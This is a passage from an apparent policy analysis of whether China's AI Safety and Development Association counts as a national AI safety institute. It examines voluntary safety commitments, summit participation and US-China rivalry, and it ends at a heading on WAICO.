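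The alliance was following the example of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI developers had signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for severe risks and explained what they would do if a model crossed them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most Chinese companies were conspicuously absent. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only one to sign at the time, and two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, followed around the Paris summit.

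In July 2025 CAICT led the revision and released the result with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, republished CAICT's account and the full text. The association's members launched the new version in their own name, as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. The English title covers both senses of *anquan*, security and safety.

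Companies that sign make seven commitments. They will:

- set up safety teams and manage risks throughout a model's life
- test models before releasing or updating them
- protect training data and users' data
- secure their computing infrastructure
- disclose what their models can do, along with their limits and risks
- research the safety of advanced AI and guard against its abuse
- take part in international exchanges and help to spread AI skills

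The first five commitments are the same as in 2024. Concordia AI reports that the commitment on research used to mention AI agents and embodied AI (AI that controls robots or other physical machines). CAICT removed these references and added a duty to assess how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", without defining them. The commitment on international exchange is new.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones, and they do on safety teams, testing before release and disclosure. But the Seoul signatories also promised to decide in advance which risks were too great and what to do about them. The Chinese signatories promise only "realistic" risk baselines and procedures for identifying and reducing risks. Their tests of large models are to concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance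 in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests would find an unreliable medical assistant but might miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

It is unclear who signed the 2025 version. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round". Concordia AI found five new names on the commitments' website (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) alongside the original 17. CAICT's announcement does not list the signatories. Both accounts could be right if the original 17 were still on the website because they had signed in 2024, and did not sign again. DeepSeek's absence would then show that it had not endorsed the new wording, rather than that it had withdrawn from the old one.

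### What is known about compliance

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments. In July it published summaries of 43 common practices on the website. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with little detail about what any one company did. The summaries show that companies report doing the kinds of things they promised, but not which companies keep which promises. CAICT said its next steps would include disclosure and testing. There is no known independent assessment of compliance and no published penalty for breaking the commitments.

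The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the signatories promised to publish a document. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, compliance was patchy around the world in October 2025, and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises. The American companies had done better on publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a comparison of leading developers, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing a framework. It rates only two of the five frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers.

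Companies that signed only the Chinese commitments, such as DeepSeek, never promised to publish such a framework. They could keep all their promises and still give outsiders much less to check than the Seoul signatories are supposed to.

Visitors to WAIC in July 2026 heard little to suggest that the commitments, which include a promise to do research on the safety of advanced AI, had changed the companies' priorities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), a set of observations from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reports that Chinese developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Several people told Graylin and his colleagues that American chip restrictions left the companies with less computing power for safety tests. These impressions come from private conversations, and some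 of the speakers had an interest in seeing the restrictions lifted.

The industry alliance, which sponsors the commitments, is still active. It held a plenary meeting in Beijing on 3 February 2026, attended by a senior MIIT official and CAICT's president, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). That month the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, the original number, which leaves out the five that joined in 2025. China Daily's account of the report credits the alliance with coordinating the commitments and does not mention the association.

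### The association in 2026

The association was still active in July 2026, under the same English name. On 18 July it held a closed-door evening dialogue at WAIC on evaluating advanced AI, setting safety standards and cooperating across borders. According to the Tsinghua institute's report, more than 70 people from China and abroad attended. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. The dialogue was much smaller than the public plenary of 2025, and the association is not known to have run a plenary at the 2026 conference. Two days before the dialogue, 29 countries had founded WAICO, a separate intergovernmental organisation, in the same city.

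Yao opened the dialogue by naming misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion" as risks from advanced AI. He argued for open methods and reproducible evaluations to build trust. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented work on safety benchmarks and on a model for grading how mature a developer's safety practices are. Participants then discussed what role AI safety research institutions should play, which the association had not settled for itself.

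The foreign guests came from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, among other countries, and included science officials from embassies. The organisers gave the guests' countries but not their employers, so it is unclear whether anyone from a foreign AI safety institute attended. The founders had created the association to talk to those institutes, but no agreement between it and any of them is publicly known.

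The organisers said the association would do research on evaluating advanced AI, develop safety standards, and represent China in international dialogue. This is a broader role than the one presented at the launch in Paris, which emphasised representation. The organisers did not mention testing models before companies release them, which is different from research on evaluation.

No source from 2026 reports that the association has gained a staff, budget, secretariat or testing role of its own. Its members still do the model testing. CAICT, for instance, invited companies to register for its first round of safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Graylin and colleagues consider the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country, but they found little public evidence that it could legally demand access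 to a company's model before release.

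## Whether China counts as a non-adopter

Researchers who study how policies spread call a country a non-adopter if it was exposed to a spreading model but did not adopt it. China is a non-adopter unless the association counts as an AI safety institute, in which case China adopted the model fifteen months after Britain and the United States. Observers agree on most of the facts but disagree on whether the association counts.

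### Equivalent, counterpart or loose network

Fu Ying treated the difference between the association and the foreign institutes as mostly a matter of naming. At the Paris forum she made a dig at the title of the AI Safety Institute, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. She said China chose the word "network" because there were already lots of institutes and the word emphasised collaboration. She also said China had been following how other countries' institutes developed, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

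Singer and colleagues think China has an AI safety institute, but in a different form. They call the association China's "self-described counterpart" to the institutes and leave the claim of full equivalence to its founders, but their paper's title includes the phrase "Built Their Own AI Safety Institute". Writing later in AI Frontiers, they counted China among the small number of jurisdictions with a dedicated institute, while describing the association as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

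Their verdict depends partly on a definition that had broadened. In November 2024, two of the three, Elmgren and Guest, described the institutes in general as "government-backed technical institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI". They admitted that the bodies varied so much that it was hard to say exactly what made one an institute. By June 2025 the definition covered any government-backed organisation with a responsibility for reducing AI risks. There were good reasons for the change, since France and India had announced their institutes in the meantime. But the association does no technical work of its own, so it fits the later wording much better and would probably not have qualified under the earlier one.

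Geopolitechs takes the opposite view. It accepts that the association seems to be China's response to the American and British institutes, but calls it "fundamentally different" from them and too loose to be a concrete organisation. It also considers the association unlikely to evaluate models in the short term, because that would depend on China's complicated system of AI regulation.

No one in this dispute, including Fu, has claimed that the association itself tests models. They disagree about how much testing, legal form and official status matter in deciding what counts as an AI safety institute.

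### Six tests

Each of the following tests is a reasonable way to decide whether a country has an institute.

| Test | What is known about the association | Does China pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Official name | "Association" in English and "network" in Chinese | No |
| Legal status as a government body | No sign that it is a government office | No |
| Own testing of models | No known testers; several members test models under their own names | No, unless members' work counts |
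| Focus on catastrophic risk | Prominent in its founders' views, but named in only one of its six proposals | Partly |
| Self-description | Its founders presented it in Paris as China's equivalent of an institute | Yes |
| Membership of the international network | Not among the ten members | No |

The name is the weakest of these tests. The American body has dropped both "safety" and "institute" from its title, but the United States is still regarded as an adopter. The European Union takes part through an "AI Office". The Chinese association has "safety" in its English name, and its web address combines "cn" with "aisi", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute.

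Legal status is more informative. DigiChina found no clear indication that the association was a formal government office, although some of its members sit under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. The official who confirmed government support in July 2025 did not say that the association was part of the government. Support alone would not make it so, because a government can support a body without being responsible for what it does.

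Whether China meets the testing criterion depends on whether one judges the association alone or the country as a whole. CAICT evaluates models on a platform called Fangsheng, which checks their answers for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality", according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built SALAD-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a model will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with an analysis of the risks posed by various Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory's researchers used Inspect, the British institute's own software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluators were coming to study the same risks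 as British and American ones, with similar methods.

China has testers, and some do work that British officials would recognise. But Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of the members' evaluations are sometimes unclear. The laboratory also published its analysis with Concordia AI, which is not a member of the association.

The test of catastrophic risk is similarly complicated, because much of China's official attention to the subject lies outside the association. TC260, the national standards committee, is not a member, but the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework covered loss of control and the danger that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to produce. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that the second version, which the committee released in September 2025, reflects growing concern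 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

This attention has not always lasted from one draft to the next, and catastrophic risks are easier to mention in a voluntary framework than in a standard that companies have to meet. An early draft of TC260's technical standard for testing generative AI mentioned "long-term risks" such as deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of the national version, which would have more authority, left those risks out.

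By self-description, China clearly counts as an adopter, although the founders' claim has become less explicit. In Paris, the organisers called the association "China's equivalent to the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, in its report on the Shanghai dialogue of July 2026, called the association a "collaborative network" and a platform for cooperation with safety institutions worldwide. The organisers still said that it represented China but did not repeat the claim of equivalence, perhaps because they thought it no longer needed saying.

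Membership of the network is better evidence of diplomacy than of adoption, because a country can be left out by the members' choice as well as its own.

### Canada, France and India

A rule that a coalition of existing organisations is not an institute would exclude China, but also Canada, France and India, which all spread the work across existing bodies. Singer and colleagues use these three countries to argue that the association's structure is not unusual.

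France is the closest match on legal form. Its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) brings together four state bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, a public research institute for digital science
- LNE, the national testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation

In Inria's interview *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, said that France's INESIA has no legal personality and that no new entity was created for it. Campus France, a public agency that promotes French higher education abroad, also says it has no new legal structure. INESIA's formal status is therefore hardly stronger than that of the Chinese association.

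Canada is a step closer to the British model. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute has an initial budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years and a dedicated office inside the industry ministry. The office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, while others do the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds academic projects, and the National Research Council carries out projects the government chooses.

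Unlike the association, these bodies were founded by governments. The Canadian industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced Canada's institute on 12 November 2024. France's INESIA opened on 31 January 2025 under the direction of the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises and the General Secretariat for National Security and Defence. India's government announced its institute the same month. In China, the member institutions announced the association, and no official confirmed the government's support until a conference speech five months later.

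Public money is a less reliable test of adoption. It separates Canada from China, because Canada set aside a budget for its institute and the Chinese association has no known budget. But France built INESIA from bodies that the state already funded, and such bodies also make up much of the Chinese association. A rule that required new money might therefore count France as a non-adopter along with China.

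The work that a government assigns is a better guide. According to Le Voyer, INESIA's tasks include supporting the regulator that applies the EU's AI Act and comparing the performance and reliability of AI systems. LNE (2025), one of its members, says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, the Canadian institute had started 13 government-directed projects and contributed to the network's multilingual tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The institute had also signed a partnership with its British counterpart to fund research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The Chinese association's founders wrote its aims themselves, and nobody is known to have given it a task that it must report on.

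Not all of these comparisons count against China. Le Voyer said that INESIA would cover a broad range of AI systems rather than only the most advanced ones, and many of the Canadian projects deal with deepfakes, misinformation or dialect bias. If the main test were a focus on catastrophic risk, the Chinese association would have a better claim than INESIA to be called an AI safety institute, because its founders asked for early warning of systems that might threaten humanity.

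An official founding act is also an imperfect test, because China's leadership can approve a body without publishing the approval. The test may therefore partly measure how openly a government works. But a published act also lets outsiders see what the government wants from a body and whether it has delivered, and they can still only guess at both for the association.

### The case that China adopted the model in altered form

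The best argument that China did adopt the model begins with the aims of the association's founders. They knew the foreign institutes, wanted to talk to them, and described their own body by reference to them. Policies rarely arrive in a new country unchanged, and this one had already changed a great deal by early 2025. If the model can take the form of a regulator in Brussels and a partnership without legal personality in Paris, it could plausibly take the form of a network centred on a university in Beijing. Chinese organisations also do the work that defines an institute. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluate models, TC260 writes standards, and the association handles relations abroad. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread across political systems while "taking different forms depending on national contexts".

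This argument has a timing problem. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were already testing models when Elmgren and Guest surveyed them in October 2024, four months before the association existed. If their work counts as having an institute, China had one before the association's launch in Paris, so it did not adopt the model by creating the association. Otherwise, the association has to qualify on its own, and the only thing it clearly adds is a way of representing China abroad. Information exchange was one of the British institute's three functions, but it supported the other two. Canada and France divided up the testing and research, whereas the association's founders have no known arrangement for directing either.

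The argument is stronger as a claim about ideas than as a claim about what the Chinese government decided to do. Chinese scientists and advisers took up a concern and a vocabulary from abroad and set up an institution to work on them.

### The case that China did not adopt it

The case for counting China as a non-adopter is that its government has publicly done little. It has not founded an institute, published a mandate or announced a budget. The claim that the association is equivalent to foreign institutes comes from the people who set it up, who made it mostly in English and to foreign audiences. They had a reason to make it because, as DigiChina observed, the association positioned China to join international discussions from which it had been missing. Accepting the claim on that basis means counting a label as an institution. The association also has no known research teams of its own.

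A defender of the association can reply that this standard is stricter than the one applied elsewhere. Elmgren and Guest noted that the EU's AI Office has regulatory functions and does almost no research, yet has in practice played the role of an institute. Institutions also change, as the British institute did when it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and early 2025 would have been too early to judge the association by what it had not yet done.

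That second point has weakened with time. By July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, the association still had no known staff or testing role. The comparison with the EU is a better argument, but it shows only that an institute need not do research. It does not settle whether an institute needs a government behind it, because the AI Office has the backing of the European Commission and legal powers, and the association has nothing comparable.

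On balance, the evidence favours the view that the Chinese government has not created an AI safety institute. It also shows that the association's founders meant it to do part of an institute's job. China is therefore best described as having no government institute but a self-declared counterpart to one. Classifying it simply as an adopter or a non-adopter would leave out one of these facts and change what an explanation of the Chinese case has to account for.

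## Summit participation as an explanation

Chinese officials attended at least three of the four international AI summits held between November 2023 and February 2026, and China signed the main text at three of them. If countries created AI safety institutes because they took part in these summits, China should have created one too. Singer and colleagues do trace the association back to the Bletchley summit, and its founders launched it at the Paris summit, but participation doesn't easily explain the fifteen months in between.

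### From attending a summit to founding an institute

The summit explanation rests on three premises:

1. **Exposure.** Officials at a summit learn how other governments organise their work on AI risk, and they meet the people who do it.
2. **Pressure.** Ministers want something to announce, and a government with nothing to announce looks idle beside its peers.
3. **A deadline.** A summit has a fixed date, which gives officials a reason to finish something they might otherwise have put off.

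If all three hold, governments that take part should create institutes just before or during a summit, and those institutes should resemble the ones they heard about.

The premises don't depend on one another. A summit could set the date for a decision that a government had already made for other reasons, or spread an idea among scientists without leading any minister to act on it. Whether summits explain the Chinese association's existence, its launch date and its form are therefore separate questions.

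### What China attended and signed

| Summit | Chinese representative | Main text | Did China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Unnamed government representatives | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Yes |
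| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unclear | New Delhi Declaration | Yes |

Wu spoke at the opening plenary at Bletchley on 1 November, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). His role on the second day is less clear. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for that day's senior meeting, and that China did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. Wu's ministry said the next day that he had been there.

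The difference matters because governments dealt with testing on the second day. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies" had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) credited the agreement to the decision to set up the British and American institutes.

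The Seoul summit had a similar division. Leaders met online on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. The organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The leaders agreed on the statement of intent from which the international network grew. Ten countries and the European Union signed it, according to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

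China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the resulting statement, in which governments agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The British hosts gave no reason, but in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* they stressed that China had taken part in person and said they looked forward to further engagement. Of the twenty governments on the official list of participants, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), only China did not sign.

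China sent a much more senior official to Paris, Politburo member Zhang Guoqing. China was among the 58 countries that signed the summit's statement, while the United States refused, according to *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025) in the state-run *China Daily*. *AI summit in Paris* (2025), from the German news outlet Table.Media, confirms that China signed.

China and the United States were among the 86 countries that, along with two international organisations, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). But few Chinese people seem to have attended. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a newsletter account, quotes a participant who called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

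China took part in the summits' general discussion of AI risk but missed the sessions most closely tied to the institutes. This only slightly weakens the premise that China was exposed to the institute model, because the British government had published its plans for the institute and anyone in Beijing could read them. Chinese officials did miss the chance to join the governments that were agreeing to build and connect such bodies.

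None of the texts China signed required it to build an institute either. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories agreed to develop "relevant public sector capability" and tools for safety testing. They did not mention institutes, and they accepted that approaches might differ with national circumstances. China could reasonably claim that CAICT's testing met this commitment.

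### The other signatories without an institute

Signing the Bletchley Declaration was not enough to produce an institute. By the Paris summit in February 2025, at least eighteen signatories besides China still had no government institute. Five of them (Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) are EU members covered by the EU's AI Office, which does much of an institute's work for the whole bloc. That leaves at least thirteen others. Some of these governments may have created an institute since then.

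Many of the thirteen have no company that builds advanced models, so nobody expected much of them. Their inaction is therefore weaker evidence than China's about whether summit participation creates pressure.

Summit participation is a better explanation when it is measured by how closely each government was involved. The eleven parties to the Seoul leaders' statement had all signed at Bletchley. By the Paris summit, at least eight of them had an institute or an official equivalent: Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Of the other eighteen Bletchley signatories, only India clearly had one, and because there were ten institutes in total by then, at most one other could have.

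Most members of the summits' inner circle had institutes or plans for them before the leaders met in Seoul, which weakens this evidence that membership led governments to create them. Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States already had institutes. CSIS noted that Canada and South Korea had announced theirs, and that the European Commission had suggested its AI Office would serve as its institute. Of the eight members, only France acted afterwards. The organisers may have brought these governments together partly because they were already building institutes.

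The host countries are better evidence that summits put pressure on governments to create institutes. Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second with South Korea. France and India co-chaired the third, and India hosted the fourth. All four countries created institutes, and France and India announced theirs in the month before they co-chaired the Paris summit. A host government has more to lose than a guest if it has nothing to announce. China has not hosted a summit in this series, and it can announce AI initiatives at its own annual conference in Shanghai.

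### The Paris deadline

The association's launch date is the strongest evidence for the summit explanation. But a loose timing test is too easy to pass, because three summits took place within about fifteen months, and every date between the first and the last was within about four and a half months of one of them. Japan launched its institute in February 2024, roughly midway between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so the launch could be described as following the first or preparing for the second.

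A summit is more likely to explain an institute's creation when the two are only days apart. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced the British institute six days before Bletchley opened. The French one opened ten days before the Paris summit. The Chinese association appeared at an official side event on that summit's last day, and that timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

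The founders also had nine months' warning of the Paris summit. China committed itself to the summit in a joint declaration with France during Xi's visit there in May 2024, according to Global Times' *China eyes global cooperation at AI summit in Paris* (2025). That was a month before Chinese scientists first spoke publicly in favour of an institute. The association's Chinese name was in use by September, but broken links on its website in February suggest that the founders were still hurrying to be ready.

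DeepSeek's success is another possible reason for the timing. The Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025 and impressed investors and governments around the world. Xue Lan, one of the association's founders, told the *Global Times* just before the summit that DeepSeek's rise strengthened China's role there. That success may have made the founders more confident, but it cannot be why they planned the association, because the name was already in use four months before R1 came out.

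The association's founders worked to the summit deadline, but the Chinese government does not seem to have needed an institute to announce. In the 9 February *Global Times* article, a foreign ministry spokesperson described China's contribution to the summit in terms of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and invited other countries to the Shanghai conference. The newspaper mentioned a Chinese side event on 11 February, titled "Progress in AI Technology and its Application", at which Xue would speak, but it did not mention the association. The side event may have been the association's launch under another title, or a separate event. After the summit, Cao also presented the 2023 initiative as China's main contribution and did not mention the association.

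Fu Ying, by contrast, felt the pressure directly when someone in Paris asked her why China had no institute. Having no answer would have been embarrassing for people whose standing abroad depended on speaking for China about AI safety. Zhang, who had Xi's initiative to present, did not face this problem.

Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. That would be a milder form of the same pressure. It would explain why officials let the founders go ahead in Paris, but it would not have required officials to build anything more.

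### Borrowed words

If the summits spread the model, the Chinese version should also resemble what other governments presented there. The launch document lists evaluation, research and standard setting as the functions of safety organisations. The association borrowed this list, which partly matches the British institute's functions, but has not taken on these functions itself.

The association's wording also overlaps with the Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not sign. Both include a call for thresholds, but the association's appears only in its English text, where the translator may just have used phrasing familiar from English writing on AI risk.

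These similarities do not show that the wording came from the summits. Yao, Xue and Zeng had been writing and signing statements with foreign scientists since before Bletchley. In June 2024, Max Tegmark's remarks at a conference in Beijing prompted Chinese panellists to speak up for an institute. The founders credited both channels in the preamble to their launch document, referring to the "intergovernmental AI summits" and to agreements "formed within the scientific community".

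Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese effort to Bletchley, but they also present it as a case of ideas spreading without formal international institutions. Both claims can be true if the summit mattered mainly as the place where Britain and the United States announced their institutes, while the persuasion happened elsewhere, among scientists who already knew one another.

The summits do not explain the association's form well. Canada, France and India had set precedents for a network by the time of the Paris launch, but the founders could have learned of these from the news. Nobody at the summits is known to have recommended a network to China.

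### Who got an invitation

The main objection to the summit explanation is that the hosts chose their guests. Before Bletchley, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would bring together a small number of countries and others "who have already done thinking in this area". If the guests were already interested in AI risk, or were simply the countries with the strongest AI industries, they would have been more likely than others to create institutes even without a summit. Comparing them with countries that did not attend would then make the summits look more influential than they were.

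One reply is that Britain did not invite China because their views were close. It sent the invitation despite accusing Beijing of running a spy in Parliament (Heren, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*, LBC, 2023). Some members of the governing Conservative Party objected, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, who wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider (Chatham House, *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda*, 2023). Even after Beijing had accepted, Sunak said he could not be completely certain its officials would come (LBC, *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*).

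This answers only part of the objection. It shows that political sympathy did not decide the invitation, but Sunak said that a serious strategy had to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers". China was there because of its rank in AI, which is also a reason to expect a country to set up an institute. China was also not new to the subject, as its scientists' earlier warnings show.

Selection can help explain why so many other summit guests built institutes, but it makes China's case more puzzling. If hosts tended to invite countries that were likely to create institutes anyway, China should have been among the first to create one, given its strong AI industry and worried scientists.

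A fairer test would compare countries that barely made a summit's invitation list with similar countries that barely missed it. The British government has not published its reasons for inviting or excluding each country, so outsiders cannot identify these borderline cases. China would add little to such a test anyway, because no country left out of Bletchley resembled it in size, AI industry and political system.

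### Whether the association needed the summits

Without the summits, the association would probably not exist in its present form, as a body for talking to foreign institutes. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had argued that a Chinese institute would give China a way into the international network, which came out of the Seoul summit. The British institute might well have existed anyway, because it grew out of a taskforce in which the government had already invested £100 million. But with fewer institutes abroad and no network linking them, the association's founders would have had a weaker case to make to officials in Beijing.

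The summits did not, however, lead the Chinese government to create an institute. Scientists took the first public step after Bletchley, and in Paris the government let others announce the China AI Safety and Development Association.

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi a year after Paris, gave China another occasion to turn the association into something more substantial, such as a body with a budget, a public mandate or its own testers. China endorsed the summit's declaration, but no source reports that it announced any such change. If summit pressure had been driving the Chinese government, this would have been a natural time to take the next step. The founders already had what they most needed from the summits, a name under which to represent China, and the government had shown no sign of wanting more.

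## Geopolitical rivalry as an explanation

While the summits brought governments together, the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, and both countries were recruiting partners for AI initiatives of their own. The geopolitical explanation starts from this contest. Applied to China, it usually combines three claims:

- **Refusal:** China turned the model down because it came from Britain and the United States.
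- **Exclusion:** the governments that built the network kept China out.
- **Leadership:** China prefers international bodies that it can lead, and put its effort into those.

The claims of exclusion, refusal and leadership need different evidence. If a government wanted to join a group, failed to get in and then started its own, the claims of exclusion and leadership would be true, but the claim of refusal would be false.

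### How the network left China out

China was not among the ten governments that founded the network in San Francisco in November 2024. According to DigiChina, individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the meetings, so the organisers admitted Chinese researchers without making China a member.

The organisers' reasons for leaving China out are unclear. DigiChina reported the theories that observers were discussing in private. One was that China had been slow to create an institute, because of friction between agencies or a lack of precedent for such a body. Another was that the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners. A third was that Chinese officials feared embarrassment if they announced an institute and were then not invited. DigiChina concluded that the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason China was left out.

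The list of members counts against that conclusion. France was a founding member, but its INESIA opened only at the end of January 2025, and Australia announced its institute a year after the San Francisco meeting. The organisers evidently did not require an institute of governments they wanted to include. Nine of the ten members had signed the statement of intent at the Seoul leaders' session, to which China was not invited. Kenya had not signed it, so the organisers could add a government from outside that group.

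The theory about "like-minded" partners therefore fits best. British ministers had used the same phrase to describe the second day at Bletchley. But this is an inference from who was there, since none of the governments has published its reasons.

It is less clear that exclusion stopped China from creating an institute. Being left out made an institute less useful for diplomacy, but it also gave Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin their main argument for having one. Fear of embarrassment might explain more. If officials worried about a public rebuff, they may have preferred to let a network of universities and research centres ask for a seat abroad, because that would not put the government's standing at risk. This would fit the government's silence in Paris, but no official has confirmed it.

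DigiChina thought in February 2025 that the association might open the way to membership in the network, though it expected opposition to continue. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026. It is not publicly known whether the association ever asked to join.

### The Entity List

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology subject to export controls. The department linked BAAI to military uses of AI. BAAI is one of the association's eight members, and it hosted the 2024 conference where Chinese scientists argued for an AI safety institute.

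The listing came six weeks after the association's launch and four months after the San Francisco meeting, so it cannot explain why China was missing from the network. It is more likely to affect whether the association could join later. The list controls exports, so American officials can still talk to BAAI's researchers, and published open-source software generally falls outside the controls. But any American official who proposed admitting the association would have to defend a partnership with a body that included a blacklisted laboratory.

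Other members of the network did not have to follow Washington's lead. Singapore, a member, has carried out joint testing with BAAI. This is a single case of cooperation, but testing is central to the institutes' work.

### Whether China refused the model

Most of the evidence for refusal concerns talks with the United States. During the Biden administration, American officials pushed to put AI risk on the two presidents' agenda. A former official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave them "a cold shoulder" because it was unhappy with export controls and saw AI risk as part of an intensifying competition. He thought Beijing changed its mind once it realised that the world expected the two powers to show leadership and that China had little to lose.

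The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. The meeting made little progress. It shows that China was reluctant to discuss safety with a rival that was restricting its access to chips, but a government can be reluctant to do that and still want a testing institute.

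Chinese scholars have since drawn the same distinction. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China and the United States could exchange methods for evaluating models and reports of safety incidents, but that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She was objecting to a junior role, not to the work that the institutes do. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects her view with several others and cautions that they do not represent official policy.

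A distrustful government also has a reason to build its own testers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. British ministers had justified their institute partly by arguing that national security required the state to do its own testing. Chen's warning supports creating a Chinese institute for the same reason.

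The claim that China rejected the institute model has the least evidence of the three. No Chinese official appears to have criticised the institutes as a Western model. The association's founders described it by reference to the foreign institutes, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses the British institute's software.

### A preference for the United Nations

Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the foreign ministry published it days before the Bletchley summit. He called for human control of AI and supported discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern the technology. He also asked for a larger voice for developing countries and opposed "exclusive groups" that would hold back other countries' AI.

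The network did not yet exist at that time, so China's preference for a wider forum cannot have been a reaction to being left out of the network. China may well have expected exclusion, though, after years of export controls.

China has kept this preference since then. The association put the United Nations first in its Paris initiative. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 called for global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A year later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should have the central role, even as he welcomed talks with Washington (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

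China's reasons for this are self-interested as well as principled. It has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and good relations with many developing countries. It would have had neither advantage in a network of ten governments, most of them American allies.

### The founding of WAICO

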